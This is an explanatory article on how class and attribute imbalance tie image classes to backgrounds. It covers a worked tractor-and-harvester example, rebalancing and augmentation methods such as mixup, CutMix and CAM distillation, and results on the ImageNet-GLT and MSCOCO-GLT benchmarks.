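# Spurious attribute correlations in image classifiers under class imbalance, and whether augmentation can break them

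## How uneven training data ties a class to its background

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that sorts photographs into a fixed list of classes such as "dog", "tractor" or "harvester". It learns from photographs that people have labelled, but the labels don't show which part of a picture matters. If most of the tractor photographs show a field, grass and soil predict the label "tractor" nearly as well as wheels and a cab do, and the network may come to rely on the background. A spurious correlation is a link like this one, between a class and something that predicts it in the training data but does not make an image belong to it. Such a link can fail at test time, for example when a tractor is photographed in a showroom.

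Photograph collections also hold many more pictures of some classes than others. A network trained on 900 pictures of tractors and 100 of harvesters tends to predict "tractor" when an image is unclear. For years researchers mostly studied these two problems separately, but they occur together in real data. In this example, harvesters are rare, and a harvester in a field shares its background with hundreds of tractors.

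### Two kinds of imbalance

The pair of machines comes from Tang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification*. Suppose that a training set holds 900 tractors and 100 harvesters, and that 90% of the tractors and 50% of the harvesters stand in fields. (The numbers are purely illustrative.)

Class imbalance means that some classes have far more training images than others. Large collections usually have many classes and a long-tailed distribution, in which a few classes hold most of the images and many hold few each. Here, tractor is the common, or head, class and harvester is the rare, or tail, class. Standard training, which the papers call empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss (the penalty for wrong or unsure answers) over the training images, with no correction for imbalance. Because head classes have more images,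 they supply more of the gradients that adjust the network. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) explains that the classifier's weights, and often its confidence scores, end up following the class frequencies.

An attribute is anything that varies between images of one class without changing the class, such as background, colour, pose or lighting. Attribute imbalance means that some attributes are common within a class and others are rare. Among the tractors, for example, 810 stand in fields and only 90 elsewhere.

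This second kind of imbalance has turned up wherever anyone has measured it. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets*, examined 12 widely used datasets. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to give every image 20 attribute values, one each for colour, material, shape and so on. They ranked the values by rarity within the class and added the 20 ranks to get a rarity score for the image. Accuracy fell as the score rose. The pattern was much less consistent for single attributes, perhaps because a rare colour often comes with an ordinary shape. The result is a correlation, and images with odd combinations of attributes may be hard for other reasons as well, but it suggests that counting images per class misses much of the imbalance in a dataset.

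The number of possible attribute combinations may explain why people don't just collect balanced data. Twenty attributes with two values each would give more than a million combinations for every class.

Attribute imbalance and spurious correlation are easy to confuse, but a dataset can have the first without the second. If 90% of the tractors and 90% of the harvesters stood in fields, both classes would have a strong attribute imbalance, but the field would not help a classifier tell the two machines apart. The correlation appears when the shares differ between classes. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines spurious correlation by comparing how common an attribute is in one class with how common it is overall, and attribute imbalance by comparing how common different attributes are within the same class.

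Checking whether a classifier depends on the field requires measuring its accuracy on separate groups of images. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) defines a group as all the images that share one class and one attribute value. The machine images form four groups: tractors in fields (810 images), tractors elsewhere (90), harvesters in fields (50) and harvesters elsewhere (50). A minority group is one that is rare because its attribute is unusual for its class, such as the tractors outside fields. The two harvester groups are small instead because the whole class is small. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group that the classifier handles worst. It can be very low even when average accuracy is very high, as Sagawa and colleagues found on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds.

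Worst-group accuracy is a reliable measure only if the groups are well chosen. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that it fell notably for most existing methods tested when the mix of bird species within the minority group changed, even though the group definitions stayed the same.

### One probability, three factors

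Before 2022, work on long-tailed recognition usually started from a simplified form of Bayes' theorem, in which the probability of a class given an image is proportional to the probability of the image given the class, times the frequency of the class. If each class looks the same in training and test images, only class frequency can bias the classifier, and correcting for it solves the problem. Tang and colleagues object that the appearance of a class does change. For example, test photographs can show tractors in settings that had no tractors in the training photographs.

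They therefore describe an image by two sets of variables. One set, c, holds the class's own features, such as the wheels and the cutting head. The other, a, holds the attributes. Bayes' theorem then gives, for a class Y,

P(Y | c, a) = ( P(c | Y) / P(c) ) × ( P(a | Y, c) / P(a | c) ) × P(Y)

A classifier should rely on the factor P(c | Y) / P(c), which is the evidence from the object itself. It measures how much more often these features occur in class Y than in images generally. Tang and colleagues assume that the frequency of the features within a class stays the same from training to test.

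The attribute-bias term, P(a | Y, c) / P(a | c), is how often the attribute appears with these features in class Y, divided by how often it appears with them across all classes. For tractors and fields it is well above 1, so a field raises the probability of "tractor" for any vehicle with wheels. The same term explains why results vary within a class. If the ratio for doves is higher for white feathers than for brown ones, a brown dove gets a lower "dove" score than a white one.

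The class-bias term, P(Y), is the class's share of the training data. It multiplies the class's score by the same amount for every image, which makes it easy to correct.

The formula does not assume that features and attributes are independent, and Tang and colleagues do not assume that a network can represent c and a separately. If it could, one could simply delete the attributes.

### Working it through

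With two classes, it is simplest to divide the formula for tractor by the formula for harvester. The denominators cancel, leaving the odds for tractor as a product of three ratios. The classifier predicts "tractor" when the odds are above 1.

For example, a harvester in a field might have a shape that favours harvester over tractor by 1.5 to 1. For simplicity, we assume that shape and background are independent within each class, although the general formula does not. The class ratio favours tractor by 900/100 = 9, and the field background favours tractor by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The odds for tractor are therefore 9 × 1.8 / 1.5 = 10.8, so the classifier wrongly predicts tractor by a wide margin.

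Equalizing the class counts replaces the 9 with 1 and lowers the odds to 1.8 / 1.5 = 1.2, which is much closer to even but still favors the wrong class. Making fields equally common in both classes too replaces the 1.8 with 1. The odds then fall to 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67, and the prediction becomes "harvester", which is correct. Equalizing only the share of fields would not be enough, because the class ratio would still give odds of 9 / 1.5 = 6.

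The table repeats the calculation for all four groups. It gives the odds that a machine is a tractor when it has the shape typical of its class, and that shape favours the correct answer by 1.5 to 1.

| Group | Original data | Equal class counts | Equal shares of fields | Both equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor in a field | 24.3 | 2.7 | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| Tractor elsewhere | 2.7 | 0.3 | 13.5 | 1.5 |
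| Harvester in a field | 10.8 | 1.2 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Harvester elsewhere | 1.2 | 0.13 | 6 | 0.67 |

With equal class counts, the classifier correctly identifies harvesters outside fields but misclassifies tractors outside fields, which it had right before. To calculate accuracy, suppose that 60% of the machines in each class have the typical shape and 40% look more like the other machine, which would give odds of 1.5 to 1. The best strategy on the original data is then to answer "tractor" every time, which is right for 90% of the images but wrong for every harvester.

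With equal class counts, the best strategy is to answer "tractor" for every field and "harvester" for everything else, whatever the shape. This is right for 90% of tractors and 50% of harvesters, an average of 70%. The rise in harvester accuracy from 0% to 50% would look like a success in a results table, but the classifier now only detects fields, and its worst-group accuracy is 0%. When fields are also equally common in both classes, the best strategy uses shape alone, and every group reaches 60%. Average accuracy on test photographs with the old backgrounds, however, drops from 70% to 60%.

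Each of these classifiers makes the best use of the frequencies in its training data, and the field is good evidence on new photographs with the same frequencies. Relying on the field becomes a fault when the settings change. How serious the fault is depends on how much evidence the classifier can get from the object itself. If shape favoured harvester by more than 1.8 to 1, equal class counts would be enough for the classifier to label a harvester in a field correctly, and above 16.2 to 1 it would do so even without them.

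### Why networks take the easy cue

The calculations assume a classifier that weights shape and background exactly as their frequencies warrant. Real networks can do worse because they tend to learn simple cues before complicated ones.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) shows that networks can ignore one of two features that each predict the class. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, pairing a 0 with a car in one class and a 1 with a truck in the other, so either half was enough to classify every image correctly. The trained networks used only the digit. Scrambling the digits ruined their predictions, but scrambling the vehicles had no effect.

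That case is extreme because both cues predicted the label perfectly. In similar experiments in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), networks ignored the complicated half when the simple half always matched the label, but learned the complicated half well when the simple half matched 95% or 99% of the time. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) finds signs of the vehicle half even in networks trained on the original digit-and-vehicle task, which suggests that a network can contain the right features and still base its prediction on the shortcut.

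LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved how this happens in a small two-layer network. The correct label depends on whether two of the inputs differ, so the network must combine them to learn the rule. A third input nearly always equals the label and can be used directly. The network learns this shortcut first, and exponentially fast. Once it classifies the great majority of examples with confidence, their loss is small, so there is little pressure to change further and the true rule stays suppressed. Accuracy tends to 100% where the shortcut holds and to 0% where it fails, even when there is enough data to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent. The proof requires exceptions to the shortcut to become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. With a fixed share of exceptions, preliminary evidence suggests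 that the network eventually learns the true rule, though without forgetting the shortcut.

Backgrounds are likely to be an easy cue for a classifier to learn. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), networks early in training learn whatever varies most across the raw images, which is often background or colour.

The amount of training data also affects which cue a classifier learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible. A rule takes a fixed number of bits to write down, plus extra bits for every image it predicts imperfectly. Suppose a background rule takes 100 bits plus 0.3 per image, while a shape rule takes 400 plus 0.1 per image. For 1,000 images, the background rule gives the shorter description,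 at 400 bits against 500. For 2,000 images, the shape rule does, at 600 bits against 700. Networks that Marty and colleagues trained on coloured digits switched cues much as this account predicts.

More data helps in this way only if the object is the better predictor in the long run. In the tractor example with equal class counts, the tractor is not the better predictor, so a classifier trained on more photographs of the same kind would still rely mainly on the field. The problem starts earlier for rare classes because their few images often share one setting, like the speedboats on open water in Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*.

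### What rebalancing and augmentation change

Rebalancing changes how much each class or group counts. One can show the model harvesters nine times as often during training, multiply the loss on them by nine, or lower the trained classifier's score for tractors. Rebalancing classes changes the class-bias term but not the share of tractors that appear in fields. If the background of each image has been recorded, rebalancing groups can change the attribute-bias term as well.

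Augmentation adds altered or synthetic images to the training data. Most augmentation is generic, meaning that it does not depend on which attribute is spurious, and three generic methods come up often.

Mixup, from Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, blends two random training images x₁ and x₂, pixel by pixel, and blends their labels y₁ and y₂ in the same proportion:

x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ and y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

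Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1 drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution, and a larger α makes an even blend more likely.

*CutMix* (Yun, Han et al., 2019) instead replaces a rectangle in one image with the same region of another. It mixes the labels in proportion to area, so a tractor photograph with 30% of its surface taken from a harvester photograph is labelled 70% tractor and 30% harvester.

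RandAugment (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) works on one image at a time. It picks N operations at random from a list of 14, including rotation, shearing and changes of colour or contrast, and applies them all at the same strength, M.

Tang and colleagues explain why such methods help. Random rotation affects tractors and harvesters alike, so rotation doesn't help predict the class, and its part of the attribute-bias term equals 1. Rotation therefore makes the training images more varied without adding bias. But a rotated tractor is still in a field, so the 1.8 in the example doesn't change.

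Mixup blends the field along with the tractor and gives the mixture a share of the tractor label. CutMix can weaken or strengthen the association. It sometimes puts a piece of a harvester into a tractor's field, which weakens it, but a random rectangle may contain only grass and still add a share of the tractor label. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OFBD*, warn that such background-only patches may make the bias worse. Targeted augmentation changes only the suspected attribute, for instance by cutting out the tractor and placing it on a street. Done often enough, this lowers the 1.8, but someone must first suspect that the classifier relies on the field.

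## Why rare classes depend on background more than common ones

In the tractor example, tractors appeared with fields because that is where people photograph them. A class can also become linked to a background, or to anything else in its photographs, purely by chance, and this happens much more easily when the class has few images. Hackstein and Bender (2025) explain why with a short calculation in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*.

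### How small samples create false cues

Take a yes-or-no feature that has nothing to do with the class, such as a cloudy sky, and suppose that half of all photographs have it. The chance that all n images of a class have cloudy skies is (1/2)^n, and the chance that none of them does is the same. The feature therefore takes a single value throughout the class with probability

2 × (1/2)^n = 2^(1−n)

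Suppose an irrelevant feature is equally likely to be present or absent in each image of a class. The probability that it is the same in all of them is 1 for one image and halves with each further image. For ten images it is 2^(−9), or 1 in 512. But a photograph has many features, and among 1,000 irrelevant ones, about two (1,000/512) will be constant across the ten images by chance. With five images there will be about 62, and with 20 almost certainly none.

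As a class grows, cues that hold for most of its images persist longer than cues that hold for all of them. In a class of 20 images, about 12 of the 1,000 features still take the same value in at least 16 images. Features that are very common or very rare are also constant across a class more often than the formula suggests. For example, a feature present in 90% of photographs has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of appearing in every image of a class of ten. However, it is a weak cue because most images in other classes have it too.

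### What images of other classes can refute

Suppose a collection has ten harvesters, all under cloudy skies, and tractors are photographed under clouds about half the time. If the collection has only ten tractors, three might easily be under clouds, and clouds would look like good evidence for "harvester". With 1,000 tractors, close to half will be under clouds, and the classifier can learn that clouds are a poor guide to the class. Extra images of the common class can therefore show that a cue is false.

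The refutation is only partial, though. A cloudy sky still favours harvester by 2 to 1, and a clear sky seems to rule harvesters out because the training data contain no harvester under one, even though half of new harvesters will have a clear sky. Adding a single harvester under a clear sky would correct this, but adding more tractor photographs cannot. Hackstein and Bender add that some cues, such as copyright tags, may rarely occur in the other classes, which then provide few counterexamples. Having far more images of common classes also disrupts training.

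One experiment tested this trade-off on Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals, used to detect tumours. The rare class had 100 images, 90% of them from one hospital, while only 10% of the common class came from that hospital. The experiment varied the ratio of common to rare images but always trained on batches balanced between the classes. Average accuracy across the four groups was lowest at a ratio of 1, where the network partly relied on colour differences between hospitals. It rose at moderate ratios and fell again at 30.

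The hospital cue in this simulation did not arise by chance, since a feature unrelated to the class would almost never match 90 images out of 100. Adding common images could not remove the correlation, because the hospital favoured the rare class by 9 to 1 at every ratio. The extra images did give the network more variety to learn from, which probably explains the improvement.

Adding rare images seems to help more than adding common ones. In further tests without the planted hospital cue, Hackstein and Bender trained the same kind of network on different numbers of images. With 100 rare and 3,000 common images, it reached an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 86.8% on Camelyon17. With 200 rare and 2,000 common images, a smaller total, it reached 92.7%. On two tasks with photographs of celebrities, the same change raised the score from 81.3% to 85.0% and from 82.2%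 to 88.4%. These networks were baselines for counterfactual knowledge distillation, which corrects classifiers with generated images. The scores fit the argument about false cues, although more rare images would help for other reasons too.

### Correlations from chance and from the source

A correlation that arose by chance disappears in new photographs, even those from the same source, so a classifier that relies on it loses accuracy on an ordinary test set. A correlation in the source, such as the habit of photographing tractors in fields, also appears in that test set and causes errors mainly when the settings change. Collecting more images of a class soon removes chance correlations but leaves those in the source as strong as before.

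Rarity can still make a correlation in the source more harmful, because a small sample may contain no exceptions. If 90% of harvesters stand in fields, 100 photographs will include about ten taken elsewhere. Ten photographs will include one on average, but there is a 35% chance they include none. The table compares the two effects.

| Images in the class | Irrelevant features that are constant, out of 1,000 | Chance that a 90% background has no exceptions |
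|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62 | 59% |
| 10 | 2 | 35% |
| 20 | 0.002 | 12% |
| 50 | practically 0 | 0.5% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.003% |

A missing exception matters because networks can ignore a complicated cue when a simple one always predicts the class, but even a few exceptions can be enough for them to learn the complicated cue.

The distinction also helps in interpreting benchmark results. Researchers made the widely used CIFAR-100-LT and ImageNet-LT ("LT" stands for long-tailed) by deleting images from balanced collections, so the rare classes were not originally photographed in fewer settings than the common ones. If those classes depend more on background, the likely reason is that they have few images left. In a naturally uneven collection, such as the wildlife photographs of iNaturalist, rare species may also come from fewer places.

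Showing the network the same rare images more often doesn't help with either kind of correlation, because every copy of a photograph has the same background. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?*, tested this kind of resampling on handwritten digits. On plain digits, it raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 0% to 77.7%. They then gave each rare class a single colour and each common class a mixture of ten, and resampling did worse than ordinary sampling on both common and rare classes. They conclude that the network had learned the repeated colours. But the coloured version also had a quarter of its labels flipped at random, so repeating mislabelled images may have caused some of the loss in accuracy.

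### Where the network finds its evidence

Wan and colleagues looked for the same problem in photographs, using class activation maps. The last layers of a typical image network produce a stack of coarse grids, each of which records how strongly one learned feature is present in each part of the image. To score a class, the network multiplies the grids by that class's weights, adds them up and averages over the image. A class activation map leaves out the averaging:

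M_c(u) = max(0, Σ_k w_ck A_k(u))

Here A_k(u) is the strength of feature k at position u, and w_ck is its weight for class c. High values in the map mark the parts of the image that contributed most to the score. Wan and colleagues rescale each map to sum to 1, so each value is that position's share of the evidence. In one of their examples, the map for a tench, a common class, covers the fish, while the map for a speedboat, a rare class, spreads over the water.

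To compare whole classes, they trained one network on the full CIFAR-100, which has 500 small photographs in each of 100 classes, and another on CIFAR-100-LT, where the rarest classes can have as few as five. For each image, they computed both networks' maps for the correct class and measured how similar the two maps were. The maps were very similar for common classes and much less similar for rare ones.

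They also found that, for an image from a rare class, the map for the most probable common class was closer to the balanced network's map for the correct class. For instance, if the most probable common class for a speedboat were "ship", the "ship" map might cover the boat better than the "speedboat" map. This suggested that common-class maps could help a network learn which regions of rare-class images to use.

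### Teaching rare classes where to look

Shortcut-resistant CAM distillation starts late in training, when the maps for common classes have become reliable. For each image from a class with fewer than 100 training images, it computes maps for the three common classes to which the network assigns the highest probabilities.

The method then scores these maps on roughness and concentration. Roughness is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring positions, and is high when the evidence lies in scattered fragments. Concentration runs from 0, when the evidence covers the image evenly, to 1, when it all lies at a single position. The "teacher" is a weighted average of the three maps that gives more weight to smoother, more concentrated maps.

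Finally, a penalty pulls the rare class's own map, M_y, towards the teacher map, M_T:

penalty = (100 / n_y) × ‖M_y − M_T‖²

Here n_y is the number of training images in the class, so a class of five images gets a factor of 20 and a class of 50 gets a factor of 2. Training minimises the usual loss plus 0.6 times this penalty. The penalty changes only the rare class's map, not the teacher.

Wan and colleagues added the method to five existing methods for long-tailed data and tested them on ImageNet-LT, which has 1,000 classes with 5 to 1,280 images each. Accuracy on classes with fewer than 20 images rose by 1.4 to 3.8 points, with the largest gain from 30.4% to 34.2%. Overall accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.3 points. On long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, overall accuracy rose in 36 of 42 comparisons and fell in the other six, by up to 1.6 points.

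Both scores were necessary. On ImageNet-LT, the full addition raised one existing method from 54.7% to 56.0%. Weighting the maps by smoothness alone gave 54.0%, and by concentration alone 53.6%, both worse than no addition. Using more than three common classes brought little further gain.

Neither score depends on where the object is, and a compact patch of sea could score well on both. The method might therefore help only because it favours the middle of the picture, where objects usually are. To test this, Wan and colleagues replaced the teacher with a fixed mask over the centre. On CIFAR-100-LT, the fixed mask lowered accuracy on the rarest classes from 31.9% to 28.7%, whereas the teacher raised it to 35.5%.

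The common classes do not have to closely resemble the rare one. For about a third of the rare images on iNaturalist, the teacher came from species in unrelated groups, and accuracy on those images still rose from 67.3% to 69.9%.

### Does a different map mean less reliance on background?

Comparing the maps measures reliance on background only indirectly. For a common class, both networks had trained on nearly the same photographs, so their maps would be expected to agree. For a rare class, one network had 500 photographs and the other perhaps five. The network with fewer photographs could produce a different map because it had learned the object poorly or confused it with a similar one, even if it ignored the background. Wan and colleagues acknowledge such alternatives and call the similarity a proxy. They also note that the balanced network's map is not necessarily correct.

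In a later test from the same work, Wan and colleagues compared the maps with hand-traced outlines of objects in photographs from Pascal VOC 2012. They divided the evidence inside the object by the evidence outside it. With their method, this ratio rose from 0.85 to 1.56, which means the object's share of the evidence rose from 46% to 61%. Accuracy rose from 78.4% to 83.2%.

This is better evidence, but they calculated the ratio on the same maps that the method trains. A map can also be centred on the object while the prediction still depends on the background. The network in this test was a transformer, which passes information between all parts of the image, so the features at the position of a boat may partly describe the water around it. And when Wan and colleagues adapt such a network, they stop the penalty from directly changing the image features.

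Changing the image itself tests background dependence more directly. Chen and colleagues took a classifier trained on ImageNet-LT and tested it on objects without backgrounds, backgrounds without objects, and objects on swapped backgrounds. They repeated the tests after adding their own method, OFBD. During training, OFBD keeps a region around the object, fills the rest with another image, and gives less weight to features that appear to come from the background.

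| Test images | Original classifier | With OFBD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 55.7% | 56.8% |
| Object only | 40.2% | 42.0% |
| Background only | 20.2% | 18.9% |
| Object on a swapped background | 31.2% | 38.2% |

The method gained 7.0 points on swapped backgrounds, compared with 1.1 on ordinary photographs, which is good evidence that it weakened the link between background and class. But the link remains strong. The classifier still predicts the correct class, out of 1,000, for 18.9% of images that show only the background.

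These figures are averages over all classes, so they do not compare rare classes with common ones. To compare them, Chen and colleagues measured the share of the training gradient that came from background regions. Under long-tailed training, this share grew over time, and it grew more for rare classes. They also found that the average background features of rare classes were further from those in the full dataset. Some of that difference is bound to occur because an average over a few images varies more, and this same sampling error produces chance correlations.

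### Borrowing backgrounds from common classes

*The Majority Can Help the Minority* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method to give rare classes more varied backgrounds. Its example is the snow goose, a rare class in iNaturalist whose training photographs all show geese on grass. Repeating these photographs adds no new backgrounds, so the method pastes patches of rare-class images onto images of common classes, which may show sky, sea or sand.

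The method, context-rich minority oversampling, is CutMix with a different way of choosing images. It draws the background image from the training set without rebalancing the classes, but chooses the patch's class with probability proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of images in that class. With 900 tractors and 100 harvesters, 90% of the backgrounds would come from tractor photographs and 90% of the patches from harvester photographs. As in CutMix, the label is weighted by the area each image covers, even if the harvester patch hides the tractor completely.

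On ImageNet-LT, this raised overall accuracy from 41.6% to 49.1%, and accuracy on the rarest classes from 5.8% to 20.5%. Ordinary CutMix reached only 8.1% on the rarest classes. In *TopoMix*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise found that CutMix with randomly paired images hardly helps the rarest classes. With a smaller network on ImageNet-LT, it raised accuracy on those classes from 4.96% to 4.98%.

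Park and colleagues also varied the method on CIFAR-100-LT to see which parts mattered.

| Training | All classes | Rarest classes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.6% | 8.7% |
| Patches and backgrounds both mainly from rare classes | 37.9% | 11.2% |
| Common patches on mainly rare backgrounds | 40.1% | 11.3% |
| Same choice of images, blended with mixup | 38.0% | 15.9% |
| Full method | 43.9% | 14.4% |

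The full method was more accurate than the version that takes its backgrounds mainly from rare classes, which supports the idea that common classes supply useful variety. But mixup did slightly better on the rarest classes, even though it blends two whole images instead of placing the rare object in a distinct new setting. Much of the gain for those classes may therefore come from choosing rare images more often. Park and colleagues reported only accuracy, so their results can't show whether the classifier relied less on backgrounds.

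Shi and colleagues later objected that a random rectangle does not necessarily separate an object from its surroundings. They used activation maps to find the backgrounds in common-class photographs and blended these into rare images, keeping the rare label. When both methods were trained for equally long on ImageNet-LT, theirs reached 23.8% accuracy on the rarest classes, against 20.5% for the method of Park and colleagues. Its accuracy was lower on the most common classes (63.6% against 67.0%) and slightly higher overall (49.7% against 49.1%).

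One method in the same comparison adds no new backgrounds. It trains the network normally, then retrains only the final layer with every class equally represented. It reached 26.1% accuracy on the rarest classes, more than either way of pasting, so higher accuracy on rare classes does not by itself show that a classifier depends less on the background.

Cutting out the object more accurately also seems to help only slightly. Chen and colleagues compared ways of choosing which region to keep in CutMix, using CIFAR-100-LT. Random rectangles gave 52.2% accuracy, regions from a segmentation model 52.4%, and regions from activation maps 52.6%. A selector that learned which regions let the classifier still favour the right class reached 54.2%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a complete outline of the object leaves too little room for a new background.

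## ImageNet-GLT and MSCOCO-GLT: what class rebalancing can and cannot fix

The usual long-tailed benchmarks change class frequencies between training and test but keep the same mix of attributes, such as background, within each class, so they can't show whether a classifier relies on background. Tang and colleagues built the benchmarks ImageNet-GLT and MSCOCO-GLT, in which the mix of attributes can change too. "GLT" stands for generalized long-tailed classification, their name for handling class imbalance and attribute imbalance together.

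### Balancing attributes without labels

ImageNet-GLT is a subset of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its long-tailed training set has about 113,000 images, with 570 in the largest class and 4 in the smallest. A second training set has 114,000 images, with 114 in every class. Two test sets have 60,000 images each, or 60 per class.

ImageNet has no attribute labels, so Tang and colleagues used clusters of similar images instead. A pretrained network summarised each image as 2,048 numbers, and k-means, which groups nearby points, then divided each class into six clusters. In their examples, the clusters separate images by properties such as material or background. The team set the cluster sizes so that in every class the two largest clusters supply 70% of the images, the middle two 20% and the smallest two 10%.

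In a class of 114 images, the two smallest clusters together hold about 11. In a class of four, they would hold 0.4 on average, which means many rare classes have no training examples from some clusters. One test set keeps the 70/20/10 split. The other takes ten images from every cluster, which raises the two smallest clusters' combined share from a tenth to a third.

MSCOCO-GLT uses real attribute labels from MSCOCO-Attribute, a set of everyday scenes whose objects are labeled for 196 attributes, such as "standing" or "striped". Tang and colleagues cropped each object into its own image. The long-tailed training set has 144,000 images in 29 classes. The largest class, "person", has about 61,000 images, over 40% of the total, and the smallest has 300. The classifier never sees the attribute labels, which serve only to choose test images.

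Attributes can't be balanced exactly because one object can have several. For example, a person with a rare attribute may also be standing, so adding that image also adds to a common attribute. Tang and colleagues therefore select the test images for each class one at a time. At each step they try every candidate, add its attributes to the running totals, and keep the one that leaves the totals most even (lowest standard deviation). The resulting test set has a more even mix of attributes than the training data, though not an equal one.

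### Three protocols and two scores

Each protocol pairs a training set with a test set, as Tang and colleagues define them:

| Protocol | Training set | Test set | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT (class-wise long tail) | Uneven classes, uneven attributes | Equal classes, uneven attributes | Classes |
| ALT (attribute-wise long tail) | Equal classes, uneven attributes | Equal classes, more even attributes | Attributes |
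| GLT (generalized long tail) | Uneven classes, uneven attributes | Equal classes, more even attributes | Both |

CLT is the conventional test. On MSCOCO-GLT, scores under different protocols are not comparable, because equalizing the classes for ALT means discarding most of the photographs of people, which leaves only 32,000 training images. Standard training reaches 50.17% under ALT and 63.79% under GLT, even though the training and test data differ more under GLT.

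Tang and colleagues report precision as well as accuracy. Precision is the share of a class's predictions that are correct, averaged over all K classes:

precision = (1/K) × Σ_k (correct predictions of class k / all predictions of class k)

Suppose a test set has 100 tractors and 100 harvesters. A classifier labels 20 images "harvester", 18 of them correctly, so its accuracy on harvesters is 18% and its precision for that label is 90%. If we lower the threshold until 70 images get the label, 45 of them correctly, accuracy rises to 45% and precision falls to 64%. The classifier now outputs "harvester" more often, but it may be no better at telling the machines apart. Tang and colleagues argue that removing attribute bias should raise both scores. When a classifier labels a harvester in a field "tractor", the error lowers accuracy for harvesters and precision for tractors.

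### Four corrections for class counts

Classifier retraining (cRT) comes from Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*. This is the final-layer retraining that did better on rare classes than either way of pasting them onto new backgrounds. It keeps the features frozen and draws equal numbers of images from every class. The probability of drawing an image from class j, which has n_j images, is

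p_j = n_j^q / Σ_i n_i^q

where q = 1 gives ordinary sampling and q = 0 gives every class the same probability. Kang and colleagues retrain only the final layer because they found that ordinary sampling produced the best features, even on long-tailed data.

Logit adjustment changes the scores of a trained classifier. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, start from the logits, the raw scores f_y(x) that a network gives each class before converting them to probabilities. They predict the class with the highest value of

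f_y(x) − τ log π_y

where π_y is the class's share of the training data and τ sets the strength of the correction. With τ = 1, this has the same effect in the tractor example as equalizing the class counts.

Balanced softmax, from Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, makes a similar correction during training. Softmax is the usual formula for turning scores η into probabilities. The balanced version multiplies each term by the number of images in the class:

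P(j) = n_j e^(η_j) / Σ_i n_i e^(η_i)

The loss uses the class counts only during training, where they account for how common each class is so that the scores don't have to. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) treats this loss as equivalent to the training-time version of logit adjustment.

LDAM, short for label-distribution-aware margin loss, makes the network separate rare classes by a wider margin. The margin is the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the highest of the others. During training, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, subtract a handicap from the correct class's score:

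Δ_y = C / n_y^(1/4)

The fourth root comes from a bound on test error. For two classes with n₁ and n₂ training images and margins γ₁ and γ₂, the main part of the bound is proportional to 1/(γ₁√n₁) + 1/(γ₂√n₂). Moving the boundary between the classes widens one margin and narrows the other, and the sum is smallest when each margin is proportional to 1/n^(1/4). In ImageNet-GLT, the class with four images therefore gets a margin about 3.5 times as large as that of the class with 570.

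Menon and colleagues point out that multiplying the loss on rare classes has little effect on a network that fits its training data perfectly, because multiplying a loss that is already close to zero changes almost nothing. Offsets and margins avoid this problem because they change which scores give a low loss.

The derivations of logit adjustment, balanced softmax and LDAM all assume that each class looks the same in training and test images, an assumption Tang and colleagues reject. None of the three formulas contains a term for the field.

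The methods are still in use. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* combines two of them and finds that retraining the final layer still helps rare classes after training with a loss that accounts for class counts. However, Ren and colleagues found that combining balanced softmax with class-balanced sampling can correct for class imbalance twice, weighting classes by roughly 1/n² instead of 1/n, where n is the number of training examples in the class.

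### What the corrections achieve

The table gives overall accuracy in per cent. Tang and colleagues ran the methods in one codebase, and all the figures are theirs except logit adjustment under ALT on ImageNet-GLT, which comes from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025).

| Method | ImageNet-GLT: CLT | GLT | ALT | MSCOCO-GLT: CLT | GLT | ALT |
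|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 42.52 | 34.75 | 41.73 | 72.34 | 63.79 | 50.17 |
| cRT | 45.92 | 37.57 | 41.59 | 73.64 | 64.69 | 49.97 |
| Logit adjustment | 46.53 | 37.80 | 41.73 | 75.50 | 66.17 | 50.17 |
| Balanced softmax | 45.79 | 37.09 | 41.32 | 72.64 | 64.07 | 49.72 |
| LDAM | 46.74 | 38.54 | 42.66 | 75.57 | 67.26 | 55.52 |

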